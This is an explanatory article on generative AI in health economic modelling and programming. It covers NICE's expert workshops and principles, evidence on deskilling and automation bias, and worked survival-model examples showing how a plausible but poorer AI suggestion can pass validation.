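# Keeping human reasoning in charge when generative AI is used for modelling and programming: the experts' case and the evidence on deskilling

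## What modelling and programming work consists of, and what is handed to AI

Generative AI writes a large share of new software, and analysts have begun to build with it the quantitative models that governments and companies use to make decisions. Many specialists welcome the help but want people to keep framing the problem, choosing the method and judging the result. Their first main reason is that people who hand over the reasoning may lose, or never gain, the skill to judge it. The second is that users cannot easily notice that a suggestion is second best if they haven't thought of the better option.

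Health economics is a useful field for examining this position because experts there have recorded their concerns in detail. They build models, which are quantitative representations of a real system, in this case a group of patients, their disease and the cost of treating it. An AI system, by contrast, is generative AI that produces text, code or analysis on request, usually using a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing).

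### From a question to a number

A health service deciding whether to pay for a new drug needs to know how much health it would get for the money. Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year at half the quality of life counts as half a QALY. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Trials often end long before the patients die. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) explains that analysts therefore estimate these quantities with simulation models that project disease, costs and outcomes under each treatment.

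In about the smallest possible model of this kind, untreated patients die at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. The share still alive after *t* years is e^(−0.25*t*), and average survival is the area under that curve, 1/0.25, or 4 years. Treatment cuts the rate to 0.20, so average survival rises to 1/0.20, or 5 years. Suppose patients spend every year in full health, and the model omits discounting (the usual practice of giving less weight to later costs and benefits). The treatment then brings one extra QALY. If it costs £30,000 more, the ICER is £30,000 per QALY.

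The arithmetic takes a minute. Nearly everything difficult about the model happened before the arithmetic started.

Someone first had to frame the question by deciding which patients to consider, whose costs to count, and what to compare the treatment with. The example compares the drug with no treatment. If the comparison were with a rival drug that also prolongs life, the gain would be less than a year, and the ICER would probably be quite different.

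The next step is conceptualisation, which means deciding what the model must represent: its structure, states, assumptions and comparisons. The example has two states, alive and dead. A cancer model normally needs at least a third, for patients whose disease has progressed. The modeller also has to choose a type of model. A Markov cohort model moves a whole group of patients between states with set probabilities, a microsimulation follows simulated individuals one at a time, and a partitioned survival model takes the share of patients in each state directly from survival curves. The example also assumes that the death rate never changes and that the drug works for as long as the patient lives. A person chose these assumptions, neither of which follows from the trial data.

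The specification is the written description from which someone builds the code. A line or two would be enough for the small model, but the specification for a real one can run to many pages, and whoever writes the code must decide whatever it leaves out.

Analysts next choose the model's inputs, such as death rates, which they often take from published studies or expert opinion. A model that uses these first estimates rarely reproduces what happens to real patients. Analysts then calibrate the model, adjusting the uncertain inputs until the outputs match observed targets such as mortality by age group. More than one set of inputs may fit the targets about equally well, so even calibration involves some judgement.

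Modellers tend to make simple mistakes at the coding stage. Most health economic models are built in Microsoft Excel, and the spreadsheet typically moves patients forward a year at a time. If it counts the survivors at the start of each year, it overstates survival by about half a year, because some of them die before the year ends. The standard half-cycle correction removes that extra half-year. If a modeller forgets the correction for both the treated and comparison groups, the two errors cancel. But if the modeller forgets it only for the treated group, a true gain of 1 year appears as about 1.5 years, and the ICER falls from £30,000 to about £20,000.

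Validation is meant to catch errors like this. A checker might set the treatment's effect to zero and confirm that both groups then live equally long, or compare the projected deaths with real records. The last step is interpretation, in which a committee decides whether £30,000 is a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, how far to trust that figure, and what to do with it.

### The same work in software

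A programmer who builds an appointment system for a clinic goes through much the same sequence under other names.

| Stage | What it means in software | Is there a single right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Working out what the clinic needs | No |
| Conceptualisation | Designing the parts, the data they hold and how they connect | No, though some designs are plainly worse |
| Specification | Writing down required behaviour | No, but it can be incomplete or contradictory |
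| Choice of inputs | Picking data sources, code libraries and outside services | Sometimes |
| Coding | Writing the program | For its behaviour, mostly yes, once the specification is fixed |
| Validation | Testing and code review | For each test, yes; for which tests to run, no |
| Interpretation | Deciding whether to release it and what early use reveals | No |

The last column matters because errors and poor choices come to light in different ways. When a program crashes, the user knows something is wrong. There is no such signal for a suboptimal suggestion, one that works and contains no error but is worse than an available alternative. To reject it, a person needs the better alternative in their consideration set, the options they have in mind when choosing.

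### Explaining, suggesting and delegation

People use AI systems for this work in three ways. A modeller can ask why the area under the survival curve equals average survival, then do the calculation herself. She can ask which other curve shapes might suit the disease, then choose among them. Or she can delegate, asking the AI system to produce the finished model and taking its answer. When the system only explains or suggests, she still does at least part of the reasoning, although accepting a suggestion without thought comes close to delegation in practice.

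Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence of how programmers divide the work with AI. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing, fixing or testing code was the main purpose of about 56% of sessions. Only 14% were mainly about planning a change or understanding how existing software works, which is the closest category to explaining. Each session got a single label, so explanations inside longer coding sessions are not counted. By default, programmers keep most of the planning and delegate the coding. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. An AI system did the classifying, and the figures leave out automated use with no person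 in the conversation.

The worry about delegation is deskilling. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, define this as a change in the job that leaves people with work requiring less skill than the original job. By that definition, an AI system that lets beginners perform like experts is deskilling, even if nobody has become worse at anything. The experts' concern is about the worker, so for them deskilling means a fall in what workers can do unaided. To measure this unaided performance, one takes the AI system away and sees how well the person does the task.

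Crowston and Bolici also note that such a fall can happen when workers lose the chance to develop skills or to maintain those they have. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it may affect a senior modeller who has not built a survival curve by hand for three years. Failed skill formation means never acquiring the skill, as when her junior colleague never learns to build a survival curve because a tool always does it for him. Researchers need to follow experienced people over time to detect decay, but they can study failed skill formation by giving beginners a new task, with and without an AI system, and testing them afterwards.

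Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the automation fails to flag. It is a separate problem from deskilling and can affect people whose skills are intact.

Both problems concern human oversight, in which a person reviews what the AI system produced and can question, correct or reject it. That person has to be able to judge the work and actually do so.

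### How much programmers hand over

For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said that AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) had written about 47% of it entirely, and that they had written about 38% with some AI assistance and 27% with none. These shares add up to more than 100% because developers answered in broad bands. One in five said they had written no code without AI help. All of these figures rely on the developers' memory.

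At the leading AI companies the share is higher. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the figure rose from 25% in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. For comparison, a study in *Science*, which Fortune (2026) reported in January, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures measure different things and do not form a single trend, but together they show that delegating code to AI is common.

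Perhaps surprisingly, about a quarter of the senior developers JetBrains surveyed leave over 80% of their code to agents, a larger fraction than among juniors, who lean more towards assistance. Anthropic found a similar pattern within sessions, where an instruction from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions by the AI system, compared with 5 for a novice. So the people with the most skill to lose often delegate the most, though they may also be the best able to check the results.

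Checking code has become a larger part of programming work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the proposed changes needed revision.

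### What AI systems do in health economic modelling

Health economists moved later and more cautiously. In October 2025 NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, published an advisory document, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles*, that listed tasks that seemed ready for AI. These included adapting a model to another country, updating its inputs, checking it and writing reports. The list also included conceptualisation, but with AI offering starting points alongside human planning. NICE thought the value of having AI build complex models was still uncertain.

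A year later, several teams reported doing just that at ISPOR Europe 2026, a conference of the main professional society for health economics. In *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models on the Development of Cost-Effectiveness Models*, Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues logged 68.5 hours building a new cancer model and an accompanying pricing tool with help from ChatGPT and Claude. They estimated that a typical project takes about 160 hours by conventional methods, which puts the estimated saving at 91.5 hours, or 57%. However, nobody built the same model without AI for comparison, and the team did not measure accuracy.

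The savings in hours were largest in programming, model construction and drafting. The largest remaining task was survival extrapolation, at 13 hours, which means deciding how patients will fare after the trial data run out. In the small example, this step is the choice to assume a constant death rate.

Other estimates of the time saved vary widely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* (2026) reports a 30–40% cut in build time, while the ISPOR session *Can Agentic AI Deliver HTA-Ready Health Economic Models?* included a report of working models built in under three hours. Much of the difference is probably because getting a model to run takes far less work than gathering the evidence for it and defending it to a committee.

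Researchers usually test whether the resulting models are correct by replication, which means giving the AI system a published model and checking whether it gets the published results. In *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools to Support Health Economic Model Replication*, Hirst and Yakob gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which had successors by the time of the conference. They used two published models, a simple decision tree for pain treatment and a cancer model that they tried in three different structures. Both AI systems produced working versions, and total QALYs matched the published values almost exactly.

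In the pain model, Claude's costs were within about 0.1% of the published figures. GPT-5.5 misread how long patients stay on the drugs and underestimated the cost of one treatment by about 10% and the other by about 18%. In the cancer model, the errors were in the incremental QALYs, the difference in QALYs between the two treatments. Claude's results ranged from 97.7% to 105.8% of the published figure depending on the structure, and GPT-5.5's from 82.5% to 103.7%.

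The totals could be right while the difference was so far off because the difference is small compared with the totals, so a slight error in one total causes a proportionally larger error in the difference. In the example, overstating treated survival by 1% (5.05 years instead of 5) overstates the gain by 5%. The gain determines the ICER. If an AI system found only 82.5% of the one extra QALY, the ICER would rise from £30,000 to about £36,400, and a reviewer who checked only the total QALYs would have seen nothing wrong.

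Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, report better figures for a tool their own company makes. Across seven models, four of which they created to cover difficult cases, the average error was 0.1% for life years and QALYs and 0.6% for costs. Here too the errors were largest in the figure closest to the decision, net monetary benefit, which puts a money value on the QALYs and subtracts the costs. They averaged 2.0%, and one result was off by 19%.

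Good replication scores show that AI systems can code a model well, but they are little evidence of how well the systems conceptualise one, because the published model already supplies the structure and assumptions. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence as a Co-Developer of Health Economic Models*, Sarkar, Patel and Cook delegated more than coding. They set up three AI agents to compare two drugs for adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The first gathered evidence from 25 papers. The second built a model with three states, for patients who respond, patients who do not, and patients who have stopped treatment. The third checked the result and fixed twelve problems, including a misapplied half-cycle correction and probabilities that did not add up to 1. Human reviewers found invalid references, as well as numbers that the first agent had copied wrongly from its sources. The third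 agent's checks could not replace going back to the papers, because a model can be internally consistent and still rest on a wrong number. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that people remained essential for judging the structure and validating the inputs.

Zasukhina and Meshkova, in *Where Not to Use AI in Health Economic Modeling*, divide the work differently. On their platform, AI agents gather evidence and help with structure and documentation, but established open-source packages do the calculation. A specification in a plain, readable format links the two and serves as the input to the simulation. To change the model's structure, the modeller edits that file and runs it again, without rewriting any code. In a proof of concept, this reduced the time needed to turn published evidence into a running simulation from weeks to hours. A modeller who can think of a different structure can also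 try it with very little effort.

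## What experts have recommended and the reasons they gave

Health economists recorded their views most fully in a 2025 project that NICE ran through its HTA Lab. Health technology assessment (HTA) means judging whether a treatment is worth its cost, and NICE uses the lab to explore new methods without committing to them. Its staff reviewed the published evidence, tested AI systems with two companies that build them, and held three workshops with outside experts.

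The project's advice is fairly mild. NICE wants AI to support people rather than replace them, and it wants people to check the work at critical stages, but it does not ask them to do all the reasoning.

### Who took part and what they thought AI was good for

NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) records 57 attendees in March, 60 in May and 42 in July, when some people may have been on holiday. NICE had invited 102 people. Most were health economists from agencies like NICE, from drug companies, or from the external assessment groups that check companies' models on NICE's behalf. A few were data scientists.

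Before the first workshop, 46 people answered an online survey about how valuable AI would be for different tasks. Most were experts in health economics (54%) or very familiar with it (26%), but 74% had little or no familiarity with applying generative AI in the field.

| Task | Share rating AI's value high or very high |
|---|---|
| Extracting data from published studies | 72% |
| Replicating models | 63% |
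| Appraising published studies | 61% |
| Reporting results | 54% |
| Combining the results of studies | 53% |
| Optimising models | 52% |
| Adapting models to another setting | about 46% |
| Conceptualising models | about 46% |
| Developing models | about 39% |

For the last three tasks, NICE published the share who rated the value moderate or lower (54%, 54% and 61%), and the table shows the remainder.

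Respondents were keenest on using AI for work that someone can check against a source, such as copying a death rate out of a paper. They were less keen on using it for conceptualisation, which means deciding what a model should contain. The difference is modest. About 25 people rated conceptualisation moderate or lower and 21 rated it higher, so the majority would have flipped if three people had changed their ratings. A low rating is also ambiguous, because one economist might think AI is bad at conceptualisation, while another might think it would do it well enough but that people ought to do it anyway.

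The answers also date from March 2025 or earlier, and the AI systems respondents knew have since had several successors. If respondents doubted AI's value mainly because those systems made mistakes, many may have changed their minds.

It is hard to tell how many workshop participants held each view, because NICE did not use a formal consensus method. In a Delphi study, the best-known method of this kind, experts rate written statements anonymously over several rounds, seeing the group's previous answers before they rate again. The organisers can then report how many people agreed with each statement. NICE's staff instead recorded the discussions, wrote up the main points and circulated draft principles for comment. Their notes show which concerns came up, but rarely how many people shared them.

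### Mistakes, and who answers for them

The experts' most common reason for wanting people involved was that AI gets things wrong. In the survey, 77% named accuracy and reliability as a barrier to using AI, and 67% named data privacy and security. None of the nine barriers in the published results concerns the loss of skill.

At the workshops, attendees said their confidence in AI fell as models became more complex. An AI system can give different answers to the same request, misread its input (for example, by confusing costs with outcomes), or fill a gap in the data with a plausible number that has no source. Such invented numbers are dangerous in a cost-effectiveness model. In the two-state example, suppose the death rate under treatment were missing and the AI system supplied 0.22 instead of the true 0.20. The figure would not look odd, but average survival under treatment would fall from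 5 years to about 4.5 and the ICER would rise from £30,000 to £55,000.

Attendees also worried about having too many models. A company that can build dozens of versions in an afternoon can submit the one most favourable to its drug. If the drug in the example worked for only the first five years, the gain would be about 0.63 QALYs and the ICER about £47,500. Either assumption might be defensible, depending on the disease, but a reviewer who received only the £30,000 version would not know that the company had tried the other. Some attendees therefore wanted the record of a model to include discarded options and the reasons for the final choice. In the principles, NICE asks for a narrower record, covering changes to the model and data sources that the modellers considered and dropped.

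Some experts doubted whether enough people could check AI-assisted work. NICE noted a shortage of trained peer reviewers, which could allow flawed work to be published and then influence policy. Smaller countries with few economists might rely on AI too heavily. AI systems that learn from old models might also repeat their mistakes.

At the first workshop, nobody was sure whether the developer of the AI system, the company that used it, the assessment group or the agency would be responsible for such errors. NICE settled this in the principles by making the organisation that submits a model accountable for everything in it, just as it would be for a model built in ordinary software. Using AI does not shift responsibility to the maker of the tool. NICE also remains responsible for its own decision if it uses AI to evaluate a submission.

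### How much human involvement NICE asks for

NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) lists 19 principles. In the fourth, which bears most directly on human reasoning, NICE calls for human oversight at critical stages, such as conceptualisation, final decisions and the interpretation of results. The overseers need expertise that fits the stage, so a doctor may have to check the disease states while an economist checks the costs. The amount of oversight should match the risk. NICE also wants organisations to report who did what, preferably with a diagram that separates human tasks from AI tasks.

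Suppose an AI system proposes three states for a cancer model. An economist and a cancer specialist look at the proposal, approve it and record that they did so. That would appear to satisfy the principle, although neither of them thought of the structure. A stricter rule would require them to sketch their own structure before seeing the AI system's, but NICE does not ask for that.

The closest advice to this comes under another principle, where NICE suggests that companies consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. Somebody would then still have to build a model in the usual way. But the purpose is to make the AI-assisted model more credible, and the advice applies only while AI is still new to the field.

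All 19 principles are advisory, and NICE warns against taking the report as a sign of its future position. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) has more authority, because it sets out what NICE expects from organisations that send it evidence. These organisations should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, declare that they used it, and explain what people contributed. The statement calls for "a capable and informed human in the loop", and its summary says that AI methods "should augment human involvement, not replace it". Here too, it seems to be enough for a person to review an AI system's reasoning and take responsibility for it.

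### Newcomers who have never built a model

At the third workshop, attendees discussing human oversight warned that the profession could lose its modelling expertise if it relied too much on AI. NICE noted that the risk was greatest among "newer professionals who have not built models from scratch". When discussing training, attendees said that if AI replaces junior economists, future experts may lack basic experience of modelling.

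A junior economist could miss out on learning to build models in two ways. She might have a job in which an AI system builds them and she forwards the results. Or the firm might never hire her, because a senior economist with an AI system can now do the work of both. Better training would help only in the first case.

This concern is important, though it takes up little of the record, because the rest of NICE's advice depends on skilled reviewers. A company can take meaningful responsibility for a model only if someone there can judge it. If people learn to judge models by building them, and AI takes over the building, there will be fewer capable reviewers as the present generation retires. That could happen even if people review every model properly today.

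The argument depends on whether people learn to judge models by building them. The attendees who raised the concern seem to have thought so, and it is a reasonable guess, since most of them learned that way, but NICE did not test it. A junior economist might learn as much by taking apart an AI-built model and asking why it has three states rather than four, or she might learn only to approve models that look familiar.

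NICE repeated the concern in its main report, citing the risk to junior economists "if GenAI tools replace foundational modelling tasks", but left it out of its 19 principles. The principle on oversight does not mention deskilling. The full text of the principle on training is about learning to use AI tools, evaluate them and interpret their output, so a firm could follow all 19 principles even if its juniors had never built a model by hand.

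NICE is not unusual in this. Yosef, Merchant and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, reviewed published expert views on AI for the HTA Lab and presented the results in November 2026. The experts wanted standards for validation and reporting, clear accountability, and better AI literacy among health system staff. The themes the team reported do not include preserving modellers' own skills.

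### Where the experts disagreed

Drug companies were more enthusiastic about AI in the early stages of modelling. NICE sent a separate survey to UK members of the industry's trade association and received 13 replies from 11 companies. All 13 thought AI had high or very high value for appraising studies, extracting data and combining results. They also strongly emphasised conceptualisation and adaptation, although NICE gives no percentages. The barrier they named most often was the lack of guidance from national bodies (77%), while 62% named accuracy.

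Thirteen people are too few to represent an industry, and companies have an interest in cheaper and faster submissions. Health economists also have a stake, since the value of their expertise depends partly on how much of the work AI can do. The companies' view deserves some weight because they build many of the models that NICE receives and know which tasks take the most time.

Even outside industry, many attendees saw a use for AI in conceptualisation. Early ideas and starting points at each stage were among the benefits they recognised most widely. Some expected AI could eventually support every stage of modelling, including work that is now too complex or expensive to do. They mentioned structural uncertainty, or doubt about whether a model has the right states and assumptions. For example, an economist who has always used three states for cancer might benefit from seeing a version with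 four.

NICE partly agreed with them, since it kept conceptualisation on its list of tasks for AI even though a small majority of survey respondents had rated AI's value for this task as moderate or lower.

Some attendees raised a different objection: they feared that the current level of scrutiny would cancel the time saved. If an AI system adapts a model in half an hour and an economist then spends a week checking it line by line, the company has gained little. The attendees discussed whether reviewers could compare the AI system's output with human decisions instead of reading every line, and suggested an "off-ramp" by which scrutiny would ease once AI use became established. NICE partly accepted this, and its principles allow scrutiny to change as the tools mature, provided that agencies first set clear criteria for when and how.

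Attendees also objected to holding AI to a standard of perfection that people do not meet. They asked for AI to be compared with typical human error rates and with models built by junior and experienced economists. The request was fair, and NICE's own validation test supported it when the AI system flagged a fault that a person had caused. NICE included the comparison with human error in its principle on validation. If a study showed that AI systems build better models than juniors do, firms would have less reason to let juniors build them, and the worry about newcomers would become more pressing.

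### The evidence behind the advice

The experts had very little evidence to work with. NICE's *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI*, produced for the project, covers six databases and ISPOR's conference presentations. The reviewers found 25 relevant studies: 18 with original research, six narrative reviews and one expert opinion. Over 90% of the studies were conference abstracts published in 2024 by commercial authors, some of whom presumably were selling AI tools. Abstracts are too short to show how a team chose its test or how many attempts it made, and the reviewers warned of a high risk of bias.

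The results were promising but limited. Seven studies reported accuracy or error rates, four reported users' experience, and three reported how long the task took. None of these measures would detect deskilling, which shows only when people work unaided.

Sharp, Lokuge and Elvidge report in *Developing Best Practice for Generative AI in Health Economic Evaluation* that only two of the 16 case studies in the review were about conceptualisation, which means deciding what a model should contain. Four were about replication, three about adapting models and three about reporting. Both the respondents who doubted AI's value for conceptualisation and the companies that rated it highly had little evidence besides their own experience.

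NICE's country-adaptation test shows in more detail what people still had to do. Value Analytics Labs, one of the partner companies, used its own tool, ValueGen.AI, to adapt an American model to the UK. The model came from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review and estimated the value of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

The tool began by rebuilding the model from the published report. NICE reports that the rebuilt version gave a figure of $360,000 per QALY for lecanemab, compared with $236,000 in the original. This 53% difference probably arose because the two versions started from different age-specific costs. The company continued with the rebuilt model, judging it fit for purpose because the aim was to adapt a model, not copy one.

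The team then relied on experts to decide which inputs had to change for the UK. The inputs chosen were the discount rate, background mortality, costs, quality-of-life weights and the speed of disease progression. ValueGen.AI searched for public UK data on each. Once the team had settled the values, the tool put them into the code and produced new results.

The UK version gave between £190,000 and £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether quality of life was allowed to vary with age. Those figures were higher than the ones in NICE's draft guidance on lecanemab. Some difference was expected because the models differed, but nobody had enough information to identify its exact source. The team also had no published UK model to compare directly with the new one. NICE adds that the company did not formally measure error rates or the time people spent on corrections. An adaptation might take about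 30 minutes once the system is in place, not counting the hours of expert help.

An error of 53% probably would not change the decision on a drug this expensive. The same error would put the £30,000 treatment in the small example at about £46,000, and a committee might well reject it.

NICE nevertheless counts the test as additional evidence for using AI to adapt models. Based on early case studies, it believes AI can do this accurately "with minimal human intervention". The test shows only that the tool could find UK data and insert it after experts had helped to decide what to look for. It leaves open whether the tool would have picked the right five inputs by itself, which matters more to anyone deciding how much reasoning to hand over. The other two tests, in which AI systems built a model from a written outline and checked an existing one, also depended on people at several points.

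### How NICE's position has moved

In 2026 NICE still holds that AI should augment people, but it now gives AI a larger part in the reasoning. An earlier NICE text, *How this position statement was developed*, described AI systems writing a model's code after "human-led model conceptualisation". The same sentence in the current statement reads "AI-assisted or human-led" conceptualisation. NICE previously saw a role for AI in several steps of modelling, and now adds "or potentially all". The current statement is dated August 2024 but cites papers from 2025, so it must have been revised after that date. The changes are in a background section on possible uses, which NICE says it does not endorse, but they are still a fair guide to what it expects to see.

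Some NICE staff are thinking further ahead. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026), a set of slides from February, listed themes for the HTA Lab's work on the future of assessment, including AI systems "trusted to perform without human intervention", with a complete literature review as the example. In Citeline's *AI Could Be Used 'In The Deliberation' Of HTA Reviews In England*, Pall Jonsson of NICE argued against treating AI as a way to speed up existing processes bit by bit and wanted to design a new process from scratch.

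NICE presented the results of that work in November 2026, and they were more cautious. Merchant, Yosef and colleagues drew on further workshops to look five years ahead in *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment*. The people they consulted favoured adopting AI in stages, starting with low-risk tasks under human oversight. They thought AI systems that reason about evidence could support human judgement but were not yet ready for routine use.

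However, the team classed developing economic models under automation, as a structured task like screening papers or extracting data. That description fits the coding well enough but not the conceptualisation, because modellers cannot determine from a source how many states a cancer model needs.

NICE also has practical reasons to use AI more. It aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030, partly with AI's help, according to its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*. The plan includes a best practice framework for AI in evidence work by March 2027. NICE intends its new guidance on AI methods to replace the position statement.

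Any such rules will depend on companies disclosing their use of AI. *Use of AI Methods in NICE Technology Appraisals* examined the 90 appraisal reports that NICE published between late May 2024 and early June 2025, and none of them mentioned AI in the economic modelling or the evidence reviews. NICE now believes that companies are using AI for several parts of this work. They may have started after those reports came out, or some may already have been using it without saying so. A reviewer who does not know that AI chose a model's structure has no particular reason to ask whether a person considered another one.

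NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes two pilots that should provide better evidence. In the first, a company will redo an old submission with AI support for tasks that include conceptualisation, construction and validation, and NICE will be able to compare the new model structure with the original. In the second, an external assessment group will review an AI-assisted submission using its standard methods, and NICE will examine how well the reviewers detect errors and how much human involvement the process needs. Neither pilot will affect live guidance, but NICE expects to update its principles in light of the results.

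## Why a poorer suggestion can pass unnoticed

The reviewers in NICE's second pilot will look for errors in an AI-assisted submission, and they have good methods for finding them. An error breaks a rule that somebody can state in advance, such as that probabilities must add up to 1 or that a drug with no effect must bring no benefit. A checker who knows the rule can find the error without knowing how else to build the model.

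A suboptimal suggestion breaks no such rule, and the better alternative usually appears nowhere in the work under review.

Whether a flaw counts as an error or a modelling choice can depend on the specification. If the specification limits a drug's effect to two years and the code applies it for life, a simple test will expose the error. If the specification doesn't give a duration, the same code is a modelling choice, and there is nothing to test it against. Longer specifications therefore help, but only with questions their writers thought of.

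### A survival model that passes its tests

In the two-state model, untreated patients die at a rate of 0.25 a year and treated patients at 0.20. Suppose those rates come from a two-year trial, and patients stop taking the drug after two years. An analyst asks an AI system for a model, and the system applies the lower rate to treated patients for life. It could instead have returned their rate to 0.25 after year two, assuming that the benefit stops with the treatment.

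Average survival is still the area under the curve, which now has two parts. The first two years contribute (1 − e^(−0.4))/0.20, or about 1.65 years. About 67% of treated patients are alive after two years and live another 4 years on average, which adds 0.67 × 4, or about 2.68 years. Average survival with treatment is therefore about 4.33 years, down from 5. The treatment now adds about 0.33 QALYs instead of 1, so the ICER rises from £30,000 to about £91,000 per QALY at the same extra cost of £30,000.

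NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for medicines. Until the change in 2026, the threshold was £20,000 to £30,000. In this model, an effect that lasts *T* years brings 1 − e^(−0.2*T*) QALYs, so we can easily work out how long the effect has to last.

| Duration of the effect | QALYs gained | ICER per QALY | Position against £25,000–£35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.33 | about £91,000 | More than double the upper limit |
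| 5 years | 0.63 | about £47,500 | Above |
| 10 years | 0.86 | about £34,700 | Just inside |
| Life | 1.00 | £30,000 | In the middle |

Committees consider more than cost, but a drug at £91,000 would normally be unlikely to be approved, while one at £30,000 would have a good chance.

Both versions run correctly, and both give the two groups equal survival when the treatment's effect is set to zero. Both also match the trial perfectly, with 67% of treated patients and 61% of untreated patients alive after two years. The trial cannot distinguish them because patients in the lifelong version gain only about 0.07 of a QALY during those two years. The other 0.93 comes from later years, which nobody has observed. By year ten, one version has 14% of treated patients alive and the other has 9%, so long-term records would show which is right, but a new drug has none.

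Neither assumption is right for every drug. If similar drugs have lost their effect once patients stopped taking them, assuming a lifelong effect is the poorer choice. The analyst can only reach that conclusion if she thinks to ask whether the effect lasts after treatment stops.

### What it takes to notice

To reject the lifelong version as second best, the analyst must have the other version in her consideration set. She must then compare the two, for example by running both. Finally, she must know enough about the disease and similar drugs to judge which is more realistic. If she fails at any point, she accepts the suggestion. Her chance of detecting the problem is a product:

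P(detect) = P(think of the rival) × P(compare, given that she thought of it) × P(rank correctly, given that she compared)

Suppose 100 analysts receive the lifelong version. Fifty think of an effect that ends, 30 of those 50 compare the two versions, and 24 of those 30 rank them correctly. The chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the overall chance of detection can be low even when the success rate at each step is fairly high.

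If every analyst who compared the versions also ranked them correctly, detection would rise only from 24% to 30%. Better comparing and ranking could not raise it above 50%, because half the analysts had nothing to compare.

If somebody showed all 100 analysts the rival version, and they compared and ranked the versions at the same rates, detection would reach 48%. The real figure would probably be lower, because those rates describe analysts who thought of the rival themselves, and the others are likely to know less about how drug effects fade. Each probability therefore has to be conditional on the one before.

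A second reviewer with the same 24% chance would raise the combined chance to about 42% if the two reviewers' blind spots were unrelated. Economists who learned from the same textbook models probably share quite a few blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller.

Deskilling and automation bias, the experts' two reasons for keeping people in charge of the reasoning, can both let a poorer suggestion pass unnoticed. Modellers draw largely on experience to come up with alternatives and judge which is better, so deskilling would make them less likely to think of an alternative or rank it correctly. Automation bias can stop even a skilled person from making the comparison.

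### Three errors and a 37% difference

NICE's construction test was close to a real case. Estima Scientific, NICE's other partner company, prepared a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs from a published model for NICE's guideline on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima's tool then had an AI system write the R code piece by piece, running and checking each piece. This took 24 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

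People checking the code line by line found three errors in 1,500 lines. Yet NICE reports that the tool's total costs and QALYs differed from the published figures by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Sonnet 3.7. Both models are now long out of date. Estima attributed most of the gap to assumptions and modelling approaches that differed from those of the human developers, rather than to coding errors. Estima was judging its own tool, and NICE gives no breakdown.

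Different assumptions are not necessarily worse, and the original modellers may have made poor choices too. NICE does not report which version was more realistic. But if Estima is right, correcting all three errors would have left most of the difference.

People noticed the difference because they had the published results to compare with. An analyst building a new model has no such results, so she would correct the three errors and reasonably feel satisfied.

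In a consultancy's experiment reported in *ChatGPT*, Treharne asked an early version of the chatbot for the structure of a model for an Alzheimer's drug. It gave a reasonable one, with states for the severity of the disease. Here too, the gaps became clear by comparison, when a diagram set the structure beside a published model of the same disease. The published model also distinguished patients living in the community from those in long-term care, which affects both costs and quality of life. Someone who had never seen the published model could easily have accepted the simpler one.

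After the construction test, NICE strongly recommended line-by-line quality control, as for models that people build. This would catch the three errors. A careful reader would also see the assumptions, but reading that an effect lasts for life may not prompt them to consider that it could end. NICE also suggested that economists give their input wherever the tool makes a pivotal assumption, which seems better suited to this problem.

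An assumption is even harder to question when the documents leave it out. NICE's main report describes the assumptions as clearly reported in the tool's technical report, but NICE's notes on the third workshop record that attendees found one major assumption missing. The tool also listed its assumptions without justifying them, so a reader would have had to find out independently why an effect was assumed to last for life.

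The AI-built model led to the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness as the original, but NICE accepts that deviations of this size could matter elsewhere. In the small example, an assumption that cut the QALY gain by 15% would push the ICER above £35,000.

### How a good solution hides a better one

Experiments on chess players suggest that people can miss a better option, even when they know it, because a good one came to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

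Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a familiar method can keep people from noticing a shorter one. He gave people five puzzles about measuring out water with jugs, which they solved by one method, and then two more that also had a shorter solution. More than 80% didn't notice the shorter solution and kept using the first method.

Luchins's participants were not experts at water-jug problems, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest, with no time limit. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

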